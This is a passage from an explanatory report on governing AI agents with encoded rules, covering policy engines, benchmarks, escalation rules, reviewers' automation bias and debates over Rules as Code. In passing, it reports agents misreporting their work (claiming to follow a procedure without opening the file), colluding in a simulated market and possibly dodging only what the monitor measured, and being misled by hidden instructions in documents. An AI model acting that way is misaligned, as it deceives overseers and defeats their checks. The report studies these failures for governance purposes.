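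### Agents that have to follow the policy while they work

An agent that drafts modules or answers students has to apply rules while doing other work. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this. The agent receives a written policy and tools, and serves a simulated customer. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. A later version, τ²-bench, includes tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the agent must then refuse.

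According to Shi and colleagues, leading models now routinely complete more than 80 percent of tasks in the airline, retail and telecom versions. Their simulated bank is harder. The best score there was 25.5 percent in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same bank, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best score has roughly doubled since the test appeared, but the best agent still fails almost half the tasks.

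Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in every one of k attempts. GPT-5.5 completed 20.6 percent of the bank tasks in all four attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same 37.4 percent chance of success, it would have done so for only about 2 percent of them (0.374⁴ ≈ 0.02). So the agent gets some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Running it again catches occasional slips but won't help with a rule it consistently misapplies.

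These scores measure whether an agent follows rules while it searches, talks and acts. Checking finished work is probably easier, because the checker has the complete document and nobody is adding new requests. The scores are still relevant to institutions that plan to give an agent the rulebook and skip a separate check.

### When several models judge the same text

Some of the most important rules can't be reduced to database entries, and a language model may have to judge whether work complies with them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined model specifications, documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. When three leading models judged whether answers complied with the same specification, they agreed only moderately because they interpreted its principles and wording differently.

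The study also looked for situations in which models' answers diverged most. Five OpenAI models were 5 to 13 times more likely to all break OpenAI's own specification frequently in those situations than elsewhere. The study found that some of the specification's principles conflicted directly with each other. Better judges therefore wouldn't remove all of the disagreement, because part of it came from the specification.

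The judges date from 2025, and newer models may agree more often. Agreement could still reflect a shared misreading, as with the encodings of European law, but disagreement is useful. If three models differ over whether a module's supervision is "appropriate", either a person needs to decide the case or the university needs to define the word.

### Whether capable models make encoding unnecessary

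The case against encoding rules as software has become stronger because current models can read a tax form and get most of the answers right without anyone writing code. Encoding is also slow, legally trained people produce different versions of the same rule, and a mistake affects everyone the rule covers. Encoding would be a waste of effort for a rule that a department applies twice a year, or one that depends mostly on judgement.

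For rules that software applies thousands of times, a rule engine gives repeatable, traceable verdicts that even a very accurate language model does not. The institution can correct a mistake in an encoded rule once and rerun every affected check. With a language model, it can change the instructions, but must then test again whether the model follows them.

Capable models also make rules easier to encode, since they can draft the code for people to review. But they make the choice between encoding a rule and having a model apply it less distinct, because a model that is good at programming may write a short program to check a module even if nobody asked it to. That program still encodes the rule, but nobody has reviewed it and it disappears afterwards.

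A model asked for a second opinion on a rule engine's result may be misled by errors in what it is shown. Xiao and Cai gave three models 69 bankruptcy cases and asked how much of a couple's property would remain unprotected from creditors. With no help, all three models answered every case correctly. When the researchers supplied intermediate amounts from the original benchmark, some of them wrong, Haiku 5.5 got only 50 right. With corrected amounts it got 68. The other two models got only a few cases wrong with either set of amounts, so the effect varies a lot between models. It would be safer to let the model reach its own verdict before comparing it with the rule engine's.

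None of these studies tests all three checkers, with the strongest models of 2026, on an institution's own rules. On present evidence, encoding is worth the effort for rules about dates, amounts, counts and required elements that many people must follow. For other rules, it is better to have a model read them and check the work, with a person available. Which rules are worth encoding will probably change as models improve, and an institution can find out by running both methods on the same sample of past cases.

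### Where the facts come from

Every checker depends on facts that come from somewhere else. When software checks building designs against building codes, much of the interpretation happens earlier, when someone labels the drawing. A modern design file stores a building as labelled objects, such as doors, stairs and rooms, with their dimensions. Software can compare the width of every door labelled as a fire exit with the minimum in the code. But if the architect has labelled a fire exit as an ordinary door, the software will skip it, and the design may pass even if the exit is too narrow.

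The finished building may also differ from the file. Ghoroghi wants agents that run buildings to have their decisions checked against a digital twin, a model of the building that sensor readings keep up to date. He warns that this model can be wrong too, because of poor calibration, drifting sensors or mistakes in its structure. In his view, it therefore needs its own auditors, declared margins of error, and a remedy for people it wrongly blocks.

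The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of formats that lets software read computer security documents. A control is a safeguard, such as requiring staff to log in with a second factor. OSCAL has separate formats for the catalogue of controls, the organisation's plan describing how its system implements them, and an assessor's findings. The separation matters because software can check that the plan has an entry for every control, but it can't tell from the entry whether the second factor is switched on. The plan is the organisation's own description of its system, so an assessor has to examine the system itself.

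A module specification resembles the security plan. The one in the example lists the essay as covering outcome 2, and the check accepted that. A specification that listed every outcome for every assessment would pass, however little the assessments tested.

Facts also have to be separated from conclusions. Dou and colleagues had to do this when they turned decisions on US immigration appeals into test cases, because the records included the appeal office's analysis, which revealed the result. They had GPT-5-mini write a version containing only the facts, and people then revised it. A university needs to do the same. "The exam includes a dose calculation" is a fact that a model can look for in the exam paper. "The exam adequately assesses outcome 4" is a judgement that largely settles the verdict, and if a model enters it in a list of facts, the engine's result will look like a calculation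 even though it depends on that judgement.

### Evidence that the agent can't write itself

The agent that did the work is the simplest source of facts, but its report isn't enough. In the handbook tests described earlier, one agent claimed to have strictly followed the procedure although it had never opened the relevant file. Agents also pass on what other people tell them. In one of Shi and colleagues' bank tasks, the agent files a dispute about a transaction, and the bank's system shows the dispute as under review. The customer then claims that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking the system again. Trusting the user in this way accounted for about 4 percent of the failures.

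Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that the agent should collect evidence it has no power to produce. He takes the idea from institutions such as medicine, where a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a verified patient record, and other bodies vouch for both. His example for software is an agent that wants to release a new version of a program:

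1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A central service, the hub, gives this request a unique number and returns a list of the evidence required.
2. The agent asks three separate services for the test results, the code reviews and the security scan. Each service signs its answer with a secret cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have. The signed answer includes the request number and an expiry time.
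3. The hub checks the signatures, the request number, the expiry times and whether any evidence is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the signed facts. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, two people must have approved the change, no review comments may be open, and the scan must have found no critical or high-risk weaknesses.

The request number stops the agent from reusing last week's test results, and the signature covers the whole answer, so any alteration can be detected. The hub blocks the release unless all the evidence is present. In a document check, missing evidence would more naturally lead to an undetermined verdict. The next section discusses whether it should also block the work.

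For the nursing module, the office that keeps the register could sign a statement that no outside body examines outcome 4. An external examiner could also read the practical exam and sign a finding that it tests dose calculation. The rule engine could use that finding like any other fact, so the institution's automated check would include a human judgement attributed to a named person.

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a compromised service or a stolen key would defeat the scheme for the facts it covers. Facts can also change between the signature and the action, for instance if a licensing body revokes a licence. Short expiry times reduce this risk but don't remove it. An agent could still divide a harmful plan into steps that each have proper evidence. The scheme also takes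 time and engineering effort, which may be too much for routine work. The support for it so far is a prototype and two worked examples, so its error rate and running costs are unknown.

### Small error rates over thousands of checks

A checker that is right almost every time can still produce many wrong verdicts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a university checks 1,000 modules against 40 rules each, which makes 40,000 checks. In 2 percent of them, the module breaks the rule. The checker detects 95 percent of the breaches and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks where there is no breach.

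| | Checker reports a breach | Checker reports a pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module breaks the rule | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Module complies | 392 | 38,808 | 39,200 |
| Total | 1,152 | 38,848 | 40,000 |

About a third of the reported breaches are false. Even careful lecturers will often have to deal with false alarms, because each module faces 40 checks and each check has a 1 percent chance of raising one. If the errors are independent, the chance that a fully compliant module gets at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent.

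The proportion of reports that are false alarms also rises as people break fewer rules. If lecturers fix their modules until only 0.2 percent of checks involve a true breach, the checker will find 76 of the 80 breaches and raise 399 false alarms. More than four out of five reports will then be wrong, although the checker is as accurate as before. Lecturers may well have stopped reading the reports by then. The university would need to lower the false-alarm rate or have someone confirm each report before it reaches the lecturer.

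Independence is a strong assumption, and how it fails depends on the type of checker. If one badly encoded rule causes all 392 false alarms, the checker flags 392 different modules under the same rule. Somebody will soon notice the pattern, and one correction will remove all the false alarms. A language model's errors may be scattered over many rules and modules, with no pattern. Running the model three times and taking the majority verdict would reduce 392 false alarms to about 12, but only if its errors were independent between runs, and the bank results suggest that they often aren't.

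These calculations depend on error rates, which an institution has to measure for itself. It can estimate false alarms by having people recheck the reported breaches. Missed breaches are much harder to find because there are only 40 among 38,848 passes. A reviewer who rechecked 500 passes at random would have about a 60 percent chance of finding none, and might wrongly conclude that the checker misses nothing. A more efficient method is to take compliant modules, break a known rule in each, and count how many of these planted breaches the checker reports. The planted breaches have to resemble the mistakes lecturers actually make, or the checker will look better than it is.

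## Deciding what an agent may do alone and what goes to a person

The institution has to decide what happens after a failed check, because the check doesn't stop anything by itself. The failed check on the nursing module could have any of four consequences.

| What follows | What happens to the module | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The lecturer sees the result and may submit the module anyway | The lecturer |
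| A required human decision | The module waits until a panel accepts or rejects it | The panel |
| A block | The submission system refuses the module | The software |
| A later sanction | The module runs, an audit finds the gap, and the department faces a penalty | Whoever imposes the penalty, a person or software |

### Preventing a breach or answering it

Researchers who study multi-agent systems have names for the last two rows. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) distinguishes *regimentation*, which makes it impossible to break a rule, from *enforcement*, which leaves the breach possible but detects it and responds. A ticket barrier regiments the rule that train passengers must pay, while an inspector who fines those without tickets enforces it.

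Regimentation is computational governance when software does the blocking, because no person decides what happens to the work. Enforcement is computational governance only when software decides the consequence. In Singh and Chopra's hospital example, software reports that a nurse has shared data, and people investigate. If the software also docked the nurse's pay, that enforcement would be computational governance.

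*Governing Governance* (2017) gives two drawbacks of regimentation. It only works where someone can build a barrier, and the barrier still holds in emergencies when people ought to break the rule, such as when a driver needs to exceed the speed limit. The first drawback applies at a university, where software can reject a form but can't prevent a lecturer from teaching dose calculation badly.

Ghoroghi thinks whether an agent may act alone should depend on how much harm a breach of the rules would do and how far the institution can trust the check. In Ghoroghi's imaginary case, the electricity grid asks an office building at 1.20 p.m. to use 120 kilowatts less that afternoon. The agent running the building proposes making the air conditioning's chilled water three degrees warmer. The software that checks the agent's plans uses a model of the building to predict 27.5°C on the top floor, give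 or take one degree. The rules forbid more than 28°C in occupied rooms and the worst case is 28.5°C, so the software blocks the command and returns the reason. The agent then proposes a two-degree rise, with extra cooling beforehand. The worst case is now 27.9°C, and the software accepts the plan 47 seconds after the grid's request.

The building has a carbon limit too, but the software doesn't use it to block actions. One afternoon's emissions are small and the forecast is uncertain, so Ghoroghi would compare meter readings with the limit afterwards and penalise an agent that kept exceeding it.

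By the same reasoning, a university has little need to block a draft module that won't run for a year, since there is plenty of time to fix it. Advice to the lecturer during drafting and a panel's decision at the end should be enough. It makes more sense to block a payment to the wrong bank account.

### How a policy engine handles a request

A policy engine is a rule engine that evaluates requests before software carries them out. Two widely used ones are Open Policy Agent, whose rules people write in a language called Rego, and Cedar. *Brain API* (2026) describes both as frameworks for expressing and evaluating rules about authorisation and governance. Suppose a university's agent handles travel expenses and wants to pay a claim for £1,400. With Cedar, the request might go through these steps:

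1. The agent asks to make the payment, and the software around it holds the request.
2. That software restates the request in four parts, which *OpenKedge* (2026) lists as principal, action, resource and context. Here they are the expenses agent, "pay", the claim, and circumstances such as the amount and whether the employee registered the trip.
3. The engine evaluates the rules. One permits the agent to pay claims for registered trips, and another requires a person's approval above £1,000.
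4. The software allows the payment, refuses it or escalates it. Cedar itself returns only "allow" or "deny", so the designers of *OpenKedge* mark certain rules as needing a person, and their software escalates requests that trigger one. This claim goes to the finance office.
5. The software records the request, the facts, the rules and the result, whatever the result was.

One of *OpenKedge*'s rules forbids an agent from changing a record's operating status if a person changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The engine can't check whether the agent deserves its score.

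Cedar also evaluates each request on its own, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limit when a rule depends on earlier actions. If the university allows three claims per employee per month, other software has to count them and put the number in the context. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that tracks earlier actions by moving between defined states as the agent's calls succeed. When the engine refuses a call, it also gives the agent feedback, which may help if the policy has wrongly blocked one way of doing a legitimate task or if hidden instructions in a document have misled the agent.

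Someone also has to decide what the engine does when a fact is missing. Refusing is safer for the expenses claim, because the employee can send the missing receipt tomorrow. Refusing a doctor who needs a patient's allergy record in an emergency would endanger the patient. An undetermined verdict should therefore block the action only where waiting does less harm than a wrong approval would.

### How many rules an engine can enforce

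*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines the written rules of three simulated agents: a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. It classifies 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 percent, as enforceable by code, nearly all of them with simple checks. For example, before cancelling a ticket, the software can confirm that the ticket belongs to the person asking. The share ranged from 17 of 18 requirements for the in-car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, whose rules a language model had written for the study.

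When the enforceable rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke them in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Putting the rules in code prevented a large class of these breaches, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal prompts the agent to try something else, whereas an agent that breaks a rule unnoticed finishes with the wrong result.

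Code couldn't enforce rules about tone, rules against inventing information, some rules about the order of steps, or rules that depend on common sense. An airline's agent, for instance, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The researchers point out that a developer could instead block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". An engine could apply that perfectly, but it is a different rule, and a customer who wrote "please pay for my hotel" would get nothing.

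There is little independent evidence from real organisations. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, announced a project on 11 September 2026 to test rules for agents that use company data, but it has no results yet. The ODI's *Machine-readable governance* describes plans for worked examples with practitioners, using existing vocabularies for permissions and privacy. The ODI asks whether software can enforce purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purposes for which it collected them. It also asks whether static rules are still suitable when an agent can read a file, combine it with a database and put the result to a new use within seconds.

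The trade press offers more advice than evidence. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* recommends placing a policy engine where agents call their tools and sending high-impact financial, legal or customer-facing actions to a person. It leaves legal interpretation and the classification of risky systems entirely to people. But it doesn't report how often such engines err or how many requests they escalate.

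### Governance graphs

A block works only if software can recognise a breach in a single request. But two companies' pricing agents might divide a market between them through a series of decisions that each look ordinary. For such cases, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governance graph, a public diagram of the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the permitted moves between them.

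Q is the set of standings, Σ is the set of signals that software can observe, and a function δ: Q × Σ → Q gives an agent's next standing. For example, δ(active, violation) = warned. One program, the Oracle, looks for signals in public records, and another, the Controller, moves the agent to its next standing and applies the penalty. A file called the manifest lists the rules in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar. In that grammar, a ban in an agent's instructions is only a norm because it has no stated consequence, which the graph adds.

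The smallest graph has two standings, active and suspended, so a small slip and a deliberate fraud lead to the same penalty. A graph with four standings allows proportionate responses and can include ways back to good standing, but someone has to choose at least 18 settings for it.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two language-model agents ran rival companies that sold the same two products. Each round they chose how much of each to make, and a product's price fell as total output rose. The companies could earn more if each took one product and left the other to its rival. The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions:

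| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Warnings, escalating fines and suspension | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. When GPT-5 Mini ran both companies, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it.

In the paper's theory, penalties deter collusion when pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit per round from dividing the market, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earned an extra $100 and the software caught a quarter of cases, the penalty would have to cost at least $400. In the experiment, fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit.

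The result is striking, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to the fines. Agents in the third condition also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it, and no condition had the notices without the penalties. The Oracle checked partly for specialisation and market concentration, and the researchers measured collusion with the same two statistics. The agents may therefore have learned to avoid what the software measured, and could in principle have colluded in other ways. An institution that chooses enforcement over regimentation accepts that some breaches will happen, and here they were common, with the software taking action in 81 of the 90 runs.

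These agents had profits to lose, whereas an agent that drafts modules or pays expenses doesn't. For such an agent, it is worth borrowing only the proposal's idea that each standing can restrict what the agent may do. If the expenses agent paid two claims wrongly, the software could move it to a standing in which a person approves every payment. The agent would regain its independence after a period without errors, so the amount of human review would depend on its record.

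### Rowe's case against reviewing every output

People are often reassured that agents will have a "human in the loop". Rowe says that the phrase is rarely defined, and that most people imagine someone reading each important output before anyone acts on it. This works when outputs are few, arrive slowly and fall within one person's expertise. Rowe expects that, at scale, a person will direct an agent that manages other agents, and will never see most of what those agents produce. The person will set goals and priorities and decide the cases that the agents escalate.

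Rowe compares this to a five-hour drive with satellite navigation. Nobody could evaluate every decision the software makes about traffic, because the traffic would have changed before they finished. The comparison works well for speed but less well for consequences. A driver learns within hours whether the route worked and loses only a little time if it didn't, whereas a university may not find out for years that its agents have been approving modules with a gap in them. Rowe asks who is responsible when a series of individually approved decisions leads to a result nobody intended, but he doesn't answer.

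Deliberating beforehand can't settle every case, because nobody can foresee them all. An escalation rule has the same weakness, because it sends a case to a person only if someone anticipated what would make the case unusual. For example, a module that meets all 40 of a university's rules but is still a bad idea would pass without a person reviewing it.

Schneider takes the reply further. He used to think online communities needed fixed software rules at their base, but he now suggests, reluctantly, that an agent could interpret a constitution written in ordinary language, including its spirit and values. Members could override the agent by a large enough vote. This would handle unforeseen cases better, but the community would lose the guarantee that identical cases get identical answers. An institution can get some of the benefit at lower risk by letting an agent, or anyone affected, send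 a case to a person even when every check has passed. It can also have people read a random sample of approved work.

### How well people review what software recommends

Escalation helps only if the person reviewing the request catches mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands, and one of its requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 with the check alone.

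Anthropic was using these figures to justify a change to its product. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which matters because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed this bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine had used online workers with no stake in their tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their own.

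Experts can be poor at telling good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Although they often rejected the advice, this didn't protect applicants from discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the European Commission.

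Studies of judges support the same conclusion. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendation 70 percent of the time, and other studies in which judges often overrode such recommendations. Some judges did better than the algorithm. How often reviewers are right when they disagree with the software therefore matters more than how often they disagree.

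The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. This is another reason not to require a written justification only from reviewers who overrule the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making sure that reviewers know they may override the software, that doing so won't harm their careers, and that their training includes cases known to be wrong. An institution could keep planting such cases after training to measure how many its reviewers catch.

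Anthropic's usage data give Rowe some support. Users approved 97 percent of requests to run a single command but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed. Most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan because they want something else. Still, users seem to exercise more judgement over a few large decisions than over hundreds of small ones.

### A rule for when to escalate

One way to choose those decisions is to compare the expected loss with the cost of review. Let p be the probability that an action breaks a rule, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of having a person review it. The agent should escalate when

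p × L > c

Suppose a payment has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong and a review costs £40, including the delay. If a wrong payment would lose £20,000, the expected loss is £100, so the agent should escalate. If it would lose £2,000, the expected loss is £10, so the agent should proceed.

The formula holds only if the reviewer catches every mistake. If reviewers catch only a share r of mistakes, the comparison becomes r × p × L > c. For the £20,000 payment, the review is worth its cost only if reviewers catch more than 40 percent of wrong payments. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would prevent £13.60 of expected loss at a cost of £40. The payment would still be too risky to leave unchecked, so the university would have to improve the review or use a different safeguard.

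Escalating even a small share of actions creates a lot of work. If agents take 5,000 actions a day and escalate 4 percent, people have 200 cases to review. At ten minutes each, that takes about 33 hours, a full day's work for more than four people. Reviewing all 5,000 would take 833 hours. An office with two reviewers could spend only four and a half minutes on each of the 200 cases, and would probably catch fewer mistakes. It would do better to rank the cases by expected loss and review only as many as it can handle properly. A checker that raises many false alarms adds to the shortage of time, because people have to review those too.

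### Why the rule fails for irreversible harm

The formula assumes an institution can average out its losses. Occasional wrong payments of £2,000 are tolerable if the university saves more on reviews than it loses on those payments. But suppose an agent deletes old research files, with a 0.01 percent chance that a deleted file was the only copy of something important. If someone values that loss at £200,000, the expected loss is £20 per deletion, and under the formula the agent should proceed. At 1,000 deletions a day, it would destroy something irreplaceable about every ten days, and the money saved on reviews couldn't recover it.

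The probability is also hardest to estimate for these actions. If the true figure were 0.05 percent, the expected loss would be £100 and the formula would give the opposite answer. The university can count wrong payments and correct its estimate, but it could correct this estimate only after losing files. Ghoroghi's building software handles uncertainty by testing against the worst case within its margin of error. The university could use the highest probability it considers plausible, though people may be unable to agree on one for rare disasters.

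Skipping a review may save one party money and harm another. If a hospital's agent changes a prescription without review, the hospital saves the cost of the review, but the patient risks taking the wrong dose. Adding the review cost and the harm together as sums of money hides that the patient never agreed to the exchange.

Irreversible actions therefore need a separate rule that doesn't depend on an estimate. The institution can forbid the agent to take them, or require a named person's approval every time. Anthropic does some of both. Its automated check has a category of actions that it should never approve, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Making the action reversible is better still, where possible. If deleted files stay in an archive for a year, someone who notices a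 wrong deletion in time only has to restore the file, and the agent can go back to using the formula.

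## Who decides what an encoded rule means, and how it is changed or challenged

A person reviewing an escalated case may find that a rule's official wording and its encoded version give different answers. Suppose someone encoded the travel rule's "less than 72 hours" as "no more than 72". An employee planning a trip of exactly 72 hours to Mexico City asks the university's software whether she has to register it. The software answers no, so she doesn't, but an auditor later reads the policy and finds that she should have registered.

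### Which version prevails

If the text prevails, the employee broke the rule by following the university's own software. Punishing her would be unfair, so a university that chooses this option also needs a rule protecting people who relied on a published encoding in good faith.

If the code prevails, she did nothing wrong, but a programmer's slip has changed the rule for everybody without a committee vote. Only people who can read the code would know the real rule, because the policy would no longer state it. Diver makes this objection to laws that a legislature writes directly in code, and he thinks encodings should never have legal effect.

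A university could also make both versions official. Canada does this with the English and French texts of its federal laws, and its courts look for a meaning that the two share. A judge or an appeals panel could reconcile two versions of the travel rule the same way, but the software would keep giving its original answer to everyone who didn't appeal.

Letting the text prevail is the best of these options, because the committee voted on the text and the people it binds can read it. But sometimes the text has no clear answer. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Utah provision that the state's supreme court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other. It also describes a federal law on Native American gaming that referred to rules on reporting and withholding tax, but cited a chapter on wagering taxes. If an encoder chose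 to follow either the description or the citation, the program would run with no sign that the statute was defective. The encoder should instead report the problem to whoever can amend the text.

### The OECD consultation and the ACM proposal

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has become more specific about this since 2020. That year, its Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI, 2020) called for an official encoded version of some government rules, but the OECD's working paper on Rules as Code left open what legal force that version would have.

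The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (July 2026) states that the legal text stays binding. It uses "law as code" to mean encodings that a state authorises and provides as shared infrastructure for public authorities, courts, companies and AI systems. Each encoding keeps its links to the text and doesn't change the law or decide individual cases. Any element that needs interpretation or discretion stays visible as such. Like Rules as Code, law as code is meant to replace the separate translations that authorities and software suppliers now make of the same law. These proposals were published for comment and are not agreed policy.

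The OECD says that law as code doesn't affect how anyone interprets the law, but also that it eliminates the gap between legal text and practical application. These claims are hard to reconcile, because somebody has to close that gap by choosing a reading of the text. A court could still reject that reading, but until then every authority that used the shared encoding would apply it.

Austria is considering a similar arrangement. On 15 October 2026 the lower house of its parliament asked the government for a report on machine-readable laws, including a plan for introducing them and proposals for pilots, according to the parliament's news service, Parlamentskorrespondenz (*Nationalrat beauftragt GeoSphere Austria mit Betrieb der nationalen Schadensdatenbank zu Naturereignissen*, 2026). news.at's *Law as Code* explains that the legal text would remain binding and that people would still make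 the decisions that involve discretion. The Federal Chancellery ran a pilot with the University of Vienna from 2022 to 2024, which an OECD database now lists as inactive.

*Computing can help fix red tape* summarises an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. That article also holds that the text takes precedence over any computable version, and it argues that computer analysis can't make the final decisions legitimate.

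Chaudhri, who co-wrote that article, proposes in the longer paper with Korth that agencies begin with their most important regulations. Each agency would own and maintain the encoded versions of its rules, using standards developed with universities and industry, and experts would validate the encoded rules. Chaudhri and colleagues add that an agency should first ask whether a rule is worth complying with, since making a bad rule easier to follow may entrench it.

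### Hildebrandt's objection to fixing an interpretation

Keeping the text binding doesn't satisfy the critics, who are more concerned with what happens when software applies the code. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues as follows:

1. Software can apply a rule only if somebody has turned it into explicit conditions.
2. That person has to remove any ambiguity, which means choosing one interpretation.
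3. The choice comes before the cases do, and nobody can foresee all the circumstances in which people will act.
4. The encoder can add exceptions, but only for circumstances that someone has thought of. The code becomes more complicated and still lags behind events.
5. When a text leaves a word such as "reasonable" open, the people in a dispute can argue about it, and an independent court has to give reasons for its answer. An encoding has settled the question before they can argue.

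Hildebrandt concludes that code-driven law merges enacting, interpreting and applying a rule, tasks that different institutions ought to perform. She doesn't rule such systems out as long as people can contest their results in court, though she thinks allowing this could lead to a surge in litigation.

Suppose a university requires nursing students to take a practical exam "in a clinical setting", and the encoder lists the hospitals and clinics that count. A flood closes the hospital, so the lecturer holds the exam in a ward the university has set up in a sports hall. A panel could consider the requirement's purpose and accept the ward. The module would fail a check against the encoded rule, because nobody anticipated that a sports hall would need to be on the list.

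The argument is less persuasive for a submission deadline, where people want a fixed meaning they can rely on. Hildebrandt answers that certainty is only one aim of law, along with justice and serving the legislature's purposes. A student who missed the deadline because she was in intensive care has a good claim to an extension, however clear the deadline was. So even a rule that software can apply perfectly needs a way for someone to depart from it.

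An encoder can also avoid the second step by leaving a term unresolved, so that the check returns "undetermined" and a person decides. This works well for terms that the encoder recognises as open-textured, but it doesn't help with "clinical setting" if the encoder thought the meaning was obvious.

*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) accepts much of the criticism but treats it as a design problem. It assumes that enactment, interpretation and application may each go wrong, and proposes separating them again inside the computer system. People could appeal against a result, and a court or other authority could overrule it. The paper rejects the easier solution of encoding fairness as more rules, partly because nobody can be certain that a formal version of fairness is right. It also argues that encodings are easier to dispute than Hildebrandt suggests, because anyone can ask whether the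 encoder considered all the relevant rules and formalised them correctly. But people can only ask this effectively if they can see the encoding. The proposal is conceptual, so it doesn't show that such a system would work.

### Diver on encoders' power and officials' discretion

Diver is more concerned with who does the encoding. Encoders choose the interpretation and decide where a person may step in when something goes wrong. He doesn't accept a "human in the loop" as a sufficient safeguard, because the encoder has decided in advance which cases the human sees.

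Whoever encodes a state's laws has to interpret them, and so takes over part of the courts' role. A university usually has no independent court, and its quality office may write a rule, commission the encoding and hear complaints about it. The encoder therefore takes less power from others, since the office was already interpreting its own rules, but no outsider can correct a bad interpretation. Trained encoders often produce different versions of the same rule, so the choice of version can make a real difference to people.

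Encoding can also remove discretion from the staff who deal with the public. The Child Poverty Action Group studied Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit, which the government designed as a digital service. According to Diver, the group found that the software's interpretation of the law departed from the legislation. Officials also could not correct this for individuals, for instance by accepting a claim earlier than usual where that would be fair. The group thought more careful design could have avoided some of the problems.

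Discretion also has drawbacks, since two people in the same position may get different answers depending on the official. But removing it from the software doesn't necessarily remove it from the institution. Diver expects that staff may work around a system that produces bad results, and there would then be no record of how they decided.

Diver also worries about policies that nobody has written yet. Denmark's government wants laws to use simple rules and unambiguous terms where possible, so that software can process more cases. New Zealand's Better Rules team found it hard to encode rules whose authors hadn't planned for encoding. Diver infers that policymakers may start to neglect aims that they can't encode. A university might, for example, replace "appropriate supervision" with "two hours of supervision a week", because software can count hours. Lecturers would find the new rule easier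 to follow, but a student who needed five hours would be worse off. Diver presents this as a risk and doesn't measure how often it happens.

### Whether an advisory encoding stays advisory

Supporters of encoding can reply that a government should publish the encoding, mark the points that need discretion and treat the results only as advice. Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes, and marking the points that need discretion keeps the encoder from deciding them. Calling the results advice is a weaker safeguard, because people may rely on them anyway.

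Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose answers people treat as legally accurate, even if they aren't. He quotes the legal scholar Le Sueur, who argues that we should treat such an app as the law and bring it under democratic control because it governs how the state treats a citizen. Hildebrandt makes a similar point about COMPAS, American software that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Judges remain fully responsible for their decisions, but she thinks the score's apparent objectivity may influence them strongly.

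Suppose a university publishes an encoding of its 40 module rules as advice. In the first year, lecturers use it while drafting, and the panel still reads the policy. By the third year, the submission form runs the checks, the panel looks only at modules that failed, and most new staff have never opened the policy. The university still calls the checks advisory, but no one would be in a position to notice if the encoding wrongly passed some modules.

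The university could test whether its encoding is still advisory by having the panel decide a sample of modules from the policy alone, before seeing the software's results. If the panel's decisions always matched those results, the encoding would probably be sound. If some differed and the panel always changed its decision to match the software, the checks would no longer be advisory.

A shared national encoding makes independent checks rarer. Separate translations of one law waste effort and treat people inconsistently, as the OECD says, but comparing them also reveals mistakes, as it did with the encodings of EU law. If every authority and company ran the same official code, an error in it would produce the same wrong answer everywhere, and people might even take the consistency as evidence that the answer was right. A government could keep some of the benefit of separate translations by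 paying a second team to encode the most important rules and comparing the results.

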